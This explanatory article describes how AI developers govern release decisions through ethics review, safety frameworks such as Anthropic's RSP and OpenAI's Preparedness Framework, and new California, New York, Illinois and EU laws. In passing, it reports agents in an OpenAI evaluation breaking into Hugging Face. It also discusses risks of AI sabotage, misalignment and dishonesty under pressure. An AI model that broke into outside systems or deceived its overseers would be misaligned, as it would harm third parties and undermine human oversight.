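# Ethics review and legal risk management at AI companies

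## What ethics review and legal risk management are

AI companies decide for themselves, mostly out of public view, which models to release, which uses to allow and what to do when someone warns of harm. Ethics review and legal risk management both inform these decisions. In ethics review, staff ask whether a product, use or decision is right, even if it is legal. Legal risk management is the work of judging whether the company's actions are lawful and finding, reducing and recording its exposure to lawsuits, fines and action by regulators. Compliance, which is part of this work, means meeting the requirements of laws, regulations and binding agreements, and being able to show that the company has met them.

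Ethics review and legal risk management often reach the same answer, since a product that cheats its users is wrong and also expensive. They differ most visibly where no law covers the question. Microsoft once turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition in body-worn cameras and patrol cars. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company called the use "premature" and that its review convinced it that the technology needed public debate and legislation. Microsoft did not cite a legal ban as its reason. The story comes from the company's own report on how it governs AI, so it is good evidence that a review could lead to a refusal, but it doesn't establish how often that happened.

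OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, addresses the two questions in separate documents. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its older policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, remains in force, and OpenAI (2026) described that policy as covering practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and coverage depends partly on how much computing power went into a model. The *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophe differently and has no such legal cut-off. OpenAI's Legal function manages updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, while a group of safety reviewers examines changes to the *Preparedness Framework*.

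Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, draws a similar distinction. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it calls voluntary, the company commits to explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. It covers legal obligations that exceed or differ from the policy in separate documents.

Ethics review and legal risk management can overlap even when a company describes them in separate documents. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes one central catalog of "legal and policy risks" that includes psychological and social harms to users. The company's ethics reviewers also give early notice of products that new laws may class as high-risk. Sometimes a legal agreement sets the ethical standard. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the agreements governing OpenAI's restructuring require its commercial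 company to consider only the mission, that AI should benefit all of humanity, when it makes safety and security decisions. An OpenAI executive who let profit decide such a question would therefore be breaking a legal agreement as well as going against the mission.

### Who takes part, and with what power

The product team builds the product and usually makes the first assessment of what could go wrong. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and an automated system directs them to the requirements that apply. The product team can change or drop its own design, but it normally cannot exempt itself from review.

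A responsible AI office writes the internal rules and examines the harder cases. Responsible AI (RAI) is the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability in AI products. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a disclosure under an international reporting scheme, the company's Office of Responsible AI defines "restricted uses", which carry specific limits. Staff must also notify the office of any "sensitive use", one that could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. So the office can attach conditions, and the police case shows that a review can stop a sale.

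A safety group deals with rarer and larger dangers, such as a model helping someone develop biological weapons. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) draws on expertise from across the company, reviews a model's test results and recommends safeguards. The group cannot block a release, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows leadership to decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members.

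The legal department advises the rest of the company and manages the documents that regulators will read. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, but the company does not let them decide whether to release a model. They probably have more influence than that suggests, because few executives will approve a launch after their general counsel has told them in writing that it breaks the law.

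Executives are responsible for approval. At OpenAI, the chief executive or their delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Anthropic requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out its safety policy, to approve its risk reports.

Boards of directors provide oversight, but what this involves varies a good deal between companies. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders regularly brief a board committee, which the company describes as providing visibility. OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board committee, has authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025). Specialists in harm at OpenAI advise the executives, who make the decisions and are also responsible for revenue and lawsuits. The directors can overrule these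 executives but depend heavily on what they report.

### Four legal terms

Some of what lawyers worry about makes little sense without a few ideas from American law.

- **Discovery** is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal records, including emails, chat messages and draft reports that nobody wrote for outsiders.
- **Attorney-client privilege** keeps confidential communications made to get or give legal advice out of discovery, with exceptions. It protects the communication and not the facts underneath, and copying a lawyer into an engineering discussion does not by itself make the discussion privileged.
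- **Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone to whom the company owed a duty of care. Much often turns on whether the company could have foreseen the harm.
- **The duty of directors to oversee risk** obliges a board to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to its attention, and not to ignore the warnings that arrive. Under the law of Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, shareholders can sue directors who fail in this, though they rarely win.

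### An invented example

Suppose a product team proposes a chatbot feature that remembers how its users felt. If a woman wrote on Monday that her father had died, the app would ask her how she was sleeping when she opened it on Thursday. The feature and the company are invented, but several of the rules below are real.

The product team asks whether the feature works and whether people want it. In a small trial, users with the memory switched on come back more often and stay longer, which the team presents as its best result.

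The responsible AI office sees the same result as a possible sign of dependence. Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy already covers products of this type, with open-ended conversation, memory and personalization across sessions. It requires teams to use techniques that prevent humanlike behavior and to set boundaries that keep users from emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. The feature would also fall under Microsoft's sensitive use review if it posed a foreseeable risk of significant psychological injury. Reviewers applying rules like these would ask whether the chatbot is comforting a grieving person or keeping them attached to it, and whether a fifteen-year-old can tell the difference. They might allow the memory for adults who choose it, refuse it for minors, and forbid the chatbot from raising a painful subject first.

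The legal department starts with the stored record. A note that a user seems depressed may count as health information under some privacy laws, which could require the company to get explicit consent and limit how long it keeps the note. The department then considers negligence. If the system has logged three weeks of worsening despair and the user comes to harm, a plaintiff will argue that the company could have foreseen the harm, and will probably obtain the log in discovery.

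Here an ethics reviewer and a lawyer may reach different answers. The reviewer may want the memory to last for months, because only a long record would let the system notice that somebody is getting worse and point them to help. The lawyer may want it deleted within a few days, because a stored warning that the company did nothing about would look terrible to a jury. The reviewer can be the more cautious one about consent, objecting that people in distress agree to anything, while the lawyer may be satisfied with a clear consent screen. They can also disagree about documentation. The reviewer may want to write plainly that some users will come to depend on the feature, while the lawyer would rather put that sentence in a confidential request for legal advice.

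The safety group might well send the proposal back as outside its remit. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Attachment that builds up over a winter fits those criteria poorly. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of that framework and into its rules on model behavior and product use. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes "harmful manipulation", but the examples are influence operations and election interference. A harm that affects many people one at a time can therefore fall outside a company's most formal review.

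The executives receive promising trial results and two sets of conditions that do not match. They may also learn that a competitor has already launched something similar. They might ship the feature to consenting adults with a thirty-day memory. This compromise is defensible, but thirty days may be too short to spot a slow decline and long enough to leave a damaging record. A good account of the decision would explain which of these concerns led the executives to choose thirty days.

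The board would probably not hear about the feature before launch. Its job is to make sure that reports of serious harm reach it. If complaints about self-harm accumulated after launch and the directors had no way to learn of them, or learned of them and did nothing, they might have breached their own duty.

### From principles to laws

Most technology companies began actively engaging with responsible AI in 2018, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who do this work. Microsoft, for example, commissioned an assessment of AI's effects on human rights that year, and in 2019 it turned its AI principles into the first version of its internal Responsible AI Standard. Its count of sensitive use reviews also starts in 2019. In the older studies, Deng and colleagues found individual advocates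 testing for bias on their own initiative, and in those from 2023 onward, more formal procedures and dedicated jobs.

In 2023, companies began publishing a different kind of document, the safety framework, which describes how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to September 19, 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in that version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. OpenAI followed on December 18 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which set up the company's Safety Advisory Group. Microsoft published its framework in February 2025.

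The companies had made these promises to themselves and could rewrite them. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its promises by July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra came near the critical threshold for hacking ability.

Laws have since made some of the promises harder to abandon. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a developer that departs from its framework can be breaking the law. In February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had violated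 it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards described in its own framework. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models able to act on their own over long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability in indirect tests or in the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Its legal defence thus relied partly on a judgment that safety staff once made under a voluntary policy. The company has also conceded that it has no definitive way to measure the ability.

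### The evidence and its biases

Outsiders can learn about these decisions from three main kinds of source, and in each of them somebody has chosen what to show.

Companies' published frameworks and reports are the best evidence of their formal rules, and a company that misstates those rules now runs a legal risk. These documents are weaker evidence of how a company handled a hard case, because companies choose what they publish. Anthropic reserves the right to redact parts of its published risk reports for reasons that include legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists, but readers get no such notice when a company never writes up a case.

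A complaint contains only what the plaintiff chooses to allege. It may quote internal messages that no company would have released, but a lawyer has picked them to win the case, and the defendant's answer may come months later. Discovery forces both sides to produce records they would not have volunteered, but privilege protects much of the legal advice, and many cases settle before a court tests any of the claims. People who leak documents also choose what to release, and readers often cannot check their motives.

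Staff can describe pressures that appear in no policy, but they choose what to disclose. They may protect an employer or try to get back at someone, and those who agree to talk may care more about ethics than their colleagues do. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues gathered, 106 relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average. Three involved observing people at work, and two were controlled experiments. Only nine included anyone from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has a large responsible AI program of its own.

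## Safety frameworks: who decides whether a model is released

A safety framework usually describes the dangerous abilities a model might have and sets out a procedure for deciding what to do about them. The procedure is the best public evidence of who has formal power over a release. Anthropic and OpenAI describe theirs in the most detail. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still cited it as the company's policy that November. OpenAI has used the second version of its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. The company was rewriting the framework by August 2026 but still used it to rate its new model, Astra, when the model was released in September.

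### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic bases its decisions on a Risk Report, which covers catastrophic risks from all its publicly released models and from some that it uses only internally. Anthropic lays out four steps in its policy:

1. The company's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues comment on it, looking for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
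3. The chief executive (CEO) and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) receive the report with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead.
4. The two of them send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees that elects a majority of the board.

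The directors receive the comments along with the report, so the CEO and RSO can't easily keep a staff objection from them. The procedure has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the CEO and the RSO. Either can presumably delay a report by refusing to approve it, although the RSO would be opposing the head of the company that employs them.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, so it makes many release decisions between reports. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automated research. For other releases, the check is that the RSO must approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions based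 on the company's risk assessments, which may be several months old.

The RSO also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This is one of the few ways the policy affects the choice of customers. The review would presumably catch a contract that promised a partner access without the filters against biological weapons, but it wouldn't catch a customer whose plans were objectionable for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Besides approving decisions under the policy, the RSO interprets it and joins the CEO in proposing changes to it. The board approves these changes after consulting the LTBT.

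Anthropic gives the final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can compare it with the public version and object if the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to judge the conclusions. If the CEO, the RSO, the board or the LTBT agrees with an objection, and the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, the company must obtain an outside review. Staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026 the policy entitled all of them to the full text. Anthropic said it made the change because some information that is important to the risk assessment is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

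Anthropic says its list of reasons for redacting the public version is incomplete. The list includes legal obligations, such as contracts with third parties. A company chooses which confidentiality terms to sign, so it has some control over what it later can't legally publish. Anthropic aims to give a brief reason for each redaction but warns that many will be very general.

### When the board and the trust must also approve

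For most Risk Reports, the board and the LTBT only receive the decision. They must explicitly approve a report when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. Marginal risk is the danger that one company adds to what other developers already cause.

In a hypothetical example, three companies sell models that could help a small group make a pathogen, and the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year. A fourth company wants to launch a similar model, which would raise the chance to 1.1%. It can argue that its launch hardly matters because it adds only 0.1 percentage points. But each of the other three could say much the same about its own model, and if all four reason this way, nobody acts to reduce the 1.1% risk. Anthropic therefore also assesses absolute risk, meaning the danger to the world if every developer had models and practices like its own.

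If Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high but still wants to proceed, partly because its own share is small, its Risk Report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Requiring the directors and trustees to vote makes sense, because "others are doing it anyway" is the argument that a company under commercial pressure will find most attractive. The trigger is weak because somebody has to judge whether the argument played a "major role", and the policy gives judgment calls on interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

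Anthropic addresses this problem by adding people who must agree, while OpenAI limits how far it can lower its own requirements. OpenAI may lower them if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promised to confirm first that the situation had really changed, to admit the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

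### What Anthropic has concluded so far

The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first document to go through the new procedure. In it, Anthropic rated both the risk of sabotage by its models and the risk that they would help people make known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from new types of chemical or biological weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Since Anthropic considered all four risks low, it did not need to rely on the marginal argument, and the CEO and RSO could approve the report without a vote by the board or the trust.

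The risk-benefit determination that the policy requires took up two sentences near the end of a roughly 100-page report. Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test, by keeping our company in position" to do potentially beneficial things. An earlier part of the report lists examples: the company gives nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, more than 10,000 scientists had used its connectors to scientific literature in the previous 28 days, other developers use its safety methods, and its staff advise policymakers.

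The main benefit in this argument is that Anthropic remains a leading AI company. Almost any release that helps it stay in front would count as beneficial, so the test is unlikely to block a release while the company rates the risks as low. Anthropic seems aware of this problem. It wrote that it does not want to preserve its position regardless of the consequences, and that the section on benefits may have to carry more weight if risks rise. As of February, the determination contained no estimate of the benefits or risks and no example of a risk that would have been too high.

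The risk ratings were less certain than the approval suggested. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding on automated research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for 11 months the company had not applied its bioweapon classifiers, which block dangerous requests, to 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict in its August report, a more serious correction than METR's.

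In February the company had listed real-time classifiers among the protections supporting its low rating. The CEO and RSO had approved an assessment that missed a large gap in one of the company's main safeguards, and none of the experts and colleagues who checked the draft had caught it. The policy did help afterwards, because it obliges Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is also more detailed, with a section on the review before Anthropic deploys a model internally and another in which Claude comments on the company's assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

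### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's staff prepare two reports on a model. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do and whether it has reached one of the framework's thresholds. The Safeguards Report covers the protections and how staff checked that they work. According to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

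The framework has two thresholds. For a model that reaches "High", OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before release. For one that reaches "Critical", it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Leadership can accept or reject the SAG's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision and, under the framework's Appendix B, can demand reports. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with some sensitive details removed.

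The SAG's independence is hard to judge from outside. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published the same day as the current framework, noted that OpenAI had not named the group's members. The article is more reassuring about the SSC, which is chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes the final decision on a release and is no longer a member of the committee that oversees it.

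The hardest known test of this procedure was Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model. On August 7, 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* that OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability in the model and was pausing work and slowing its development. Eleven days later, OpenAI described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and set out stronger monitoring and security for its research. The new monitoring required about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin.

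OpenAI began releasing the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first report. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* described it as the first OpenAI system to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra found and exploited two such flaws in testing. A limited set of organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow over the next few days. The widely available version helps with defensive work, such as checking code for weaknesses, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack.

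This is fairly good evidence that a framework can change what a company does, since OpenAI slowed an important model and accepted a substantial setback before any customer had used it. But the framework may not have been the only cause. Agents running in an OpenAI evaluation had just broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company gave that incident as another reason for the new safeguards. Lawyers worried about a second break-in would probably have wanted the same delay. The release also doesn't show what the SAG advised, because leadership could have gone ahead whatever the advice was.

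### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Four other large developers published frameworks in 2025 describing their procedures. These cover who decides more briefly, and a company may revise its framework at any time.

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. Once a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The company makes the model generally available only after "the appropriate governance body" has found it adequate. Outsiders can't tell from that phrase who sits on the body or whether its members are also responsible for the product's sales.

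Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) lets a leadership group approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios and the company could not reduce the danger. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold depend on how much risk the model adds, so Meta's model may not count as critical if people could carry out the same attack with a competitor's model.

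Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) is closest to Anthropic's policy in weighing benefits. Staff send a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. In it, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives make the final decision.

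xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, relied more on numbers in its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). It set a target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about dangerous topics such as biological weapons. It also aimed for a model that lies less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders can check a fixed number more easily than they can check an executive's judgment, but half is a very generous limit, and a company can meet a target like this without having made its model safe. xAI planned to appoint a "risk owner" for each main danger and did not say who approves a release.

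| Company and framework | Who drafts | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Internal experts, with comments from staff | CEO and RSO; also the board and LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role | Nobody named, but the board and LTBT can refuse approval where it is required | Board, LTBT, at least 200 employees in full, the public in redacted form |
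| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Staff write the reports and the SAG makes a recommendation | CEO or a delegate | The board | SSC, employees who ask for a summary, the public with each major release |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Staff prepare a safety case | "The appropriate governance body" | Nobody named | Governments, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public |
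| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership group | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff write an assessment and a recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Nobody named | The public, in a summary of capabilities and risks |
| xAI (August 2025) | Risk owners for each main danger | Nobody named | Nobody named | Law enforcement, if there is an imminent threat |

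"Nobody named" refers only to the frameworks. Any board of directors can overrule its executives under ordinary company law. OpenAI is unusual in putting this power in writing for safety decisions, which would make it harder for its directors to claim afterwards that they weren't responsible for a release.

### Whether these are ethics reviews

The procedures at Anthropic and Microsoft qualify as ethics reviews because someone has to argue that a model's benefits justify its risks, and an executive has to agree. OpenAI's procedure qualifies less clearly because it centers on whether safeguards have reduced a danger enough, which is closer to an engineering safety check. However, OpenAI's leaders do accept the remaining risk on everyone else's behalf.

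But the reviews cover very little of what a company might do wrong. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Hacking, the ability that slowed Astra, is not one of them. In the February report, Anthropic named child safety, political bias, self-harm, encouraging delusions and AI's effects on jobs as subjects for its other research teams. The CEO can sign a Risk Report without anyone having considered the use of copyrighted books in training. The reviews cover the choice of customers only if a contract conflicts with the policy.

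Anthropic keeps this scope narrow because it believes that studying a few dangers closely produces better safeguards than analyzing many thinly. It chooses the dangers partly by expected damage, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size. It also asks whether AI adds something that other technology does not, whether the scenario is plausible given how rare such attacks have been, and whether there would be early warning. Prevention matters more when there would be no warning. For example, a company can change a chatbot after noticing that it upsets users, but it can't undo an epidemic that its model helped someone start. OpenAI's criteria for choosing which capabilities to track lead to a similar list.

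That is a good reason to give catastrophes a special procedure, but a weaker reason to leave other harms without a comparable one. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, is less severe than an epidemic but much more likely. These frameworks don't require anyone to publish a risk-benefit determination on it, or the CEO to approve one. Anthropic's usage policy and research may deal with many such harms well, but without the approvals and disclosures that apply to biological weapons.

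A cost-benefit test is also a narrow kind of ethics. It adds up harms and benefits across society but leaves out whether the people who bear the risk agreed to it and whether they are the ones who benefit. The people who apply the test work for the company that earns money from a favorable result.

### Why Anthropic gave up its fixed commitments

The early frameworks were stricter on paper. As late as version 2.2 of its policy (May 2025), Anthropic repeated its original promise not to go ahead without adequate protections. Such promises were partly meant to change priorities inside the company. A developer of the idea recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to create "forcing functions". If a company has declared a model unsafe to train without a particular protection, its staff have a strong reason to finish that protection quickly.

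Version 3, which Anthropic published on February 24, 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It calls those recommendations ambitious and cannot commit to following them alone. Its main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research, so the world may end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

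Anthropic's other reason is that fixed rules have been hard to apply. After the first year, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. By February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it was saying that it could not easily rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It also found specific lists of required safeguards for future models too rigid, and it now asks developers to make a "strong argument" that a risk is contained.

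Critics reply that this leaves very little to hold the company to. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", which works only if readers trust the company. He also objected that Anthropic reserves the right to do less than it recommends for the whole industry, even though it describes those recommendations as what it would take to keep the world reasonably safe.

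GovAI's researchers were more sympathetic. They preferred a company that is honest about its constraints to one that retains commitments it will not follow. They valued the Risk Reports, although these still rely largely on what the company chooses to report. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The collective action argument has some force. A promise to stop whatever others do could, in some circumstances, hand the lead to a less careful company. But the argument justifies going ahead only when rivals are close behind and careless, not when a company is well in front. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has or will soon have a model that crosses its threshold for automated research and no competitor will have one soon. It would delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also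 promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk from their models and it has not yet matched them. Both promises depend on knowing what rivals are doing in secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information, so promises that require "clear evidence" about competitors may rarely apply.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

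The threshold for automated research soon became a practical question. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are improving at double their normal pace, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of roughly 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

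Anthropic changed the definition twice in 2026. In April it clarified that the threshold meant doubled progress, not doubled productivity per researcher. In July it decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically while the overall pace stayed level or slowed, because the threshold should capture the start of a runaway process. The revisions may well have been improvements, but Anthropic was redefining a threshold that affects its own decisions as it came close to reaching it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

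On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Outsiders thus learned of a major safety judgment from a document written for investors, probably because a company selling shares faces legal trouble if it hides an important risk.

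The determination has fewer consequences than it might have had under the old policy. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required safeguards if AI progress accelerated dramatically, and the company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. Under version 3.4, its own plan at this threshold consists of ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models, stronger attempts to break its own safeguards, and Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic recommends more for the industry as a whole, including security good enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, which is one of the measures it says it cannot commit to alone. Even the rule on outside review is open to argument, because it applies to reports on models that cross the threshold, and Anthropic had said a day earlier that it did not think its newest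 released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. In an essay, he also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

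Anthropic's choice to wait supports its claim that it can hold back without a rule requiring it to. But the wait was less than a quarter as long as the shortest one its chief executive recommends, which shows the limits of relying on discretion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a full stop would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Under the company's policy, he and the RSO would make that judgment, and the board and the trust would have to agree only if the case for continuing relied heavily on the risks competitors already pose.

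## Documents written to meet legal duties

No law required safety frameworks when Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first ones. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, now requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. Similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in 2027, and the European Union has been able to fine developers of the most capable models since August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by writing separate compliance documents and keeping their older policies as voluntary ones.

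### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists ten subjects that these companies' frameworks must cover, including the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its review of safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively itself, and the "internal governance practices" that make staff follow the framework.

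The law leaves the document's content to the company. It doesn't define how much risk is too much or require that anyone be able to stop a release. A company could comply by describing a procedure in which one executive decides everything, and then following it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the year before.

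With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and of how far outsiders took part in them. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It can change its framework at any time, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

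New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law because legislators replaced the original text with a version close to it. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them (New York State Senate, 2026). A vague statement of intent is less likely to satisfy New York's wording. New York is also setting up an office inside its financial regulator that can add reporting requirements without a new law. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Negotiations had weakened the act, which has lower fines than the original proposal and no outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

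The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and its fee can't depend on the result. It reports whether the company has substantially complied and explains any material departures. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", so it has to consider whether the people in charge of safety have real authority. The rest of the audit checks only whether the company followed its own procedures. An auditor could, for example, confirm that OpenAI's chief executive received the Safety Advisory Group's advice without judging whether he was right to reject it.

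Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all of them.

In Europe, the AI Act sets duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". One way to meet them is to follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted. The Code is stricter about internal decisions than the state laws are. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign must base their decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and must assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organization. Each company still defines "acceptable" for itself.

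| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Internal governance | Describe the practices that put the framework into effect | Describe them "in detail" | Same as California | Assign responsibility for risk; release only if the risk is acceptable |
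| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Describe any use of outside assessors | Same as California | Independent audit every year | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
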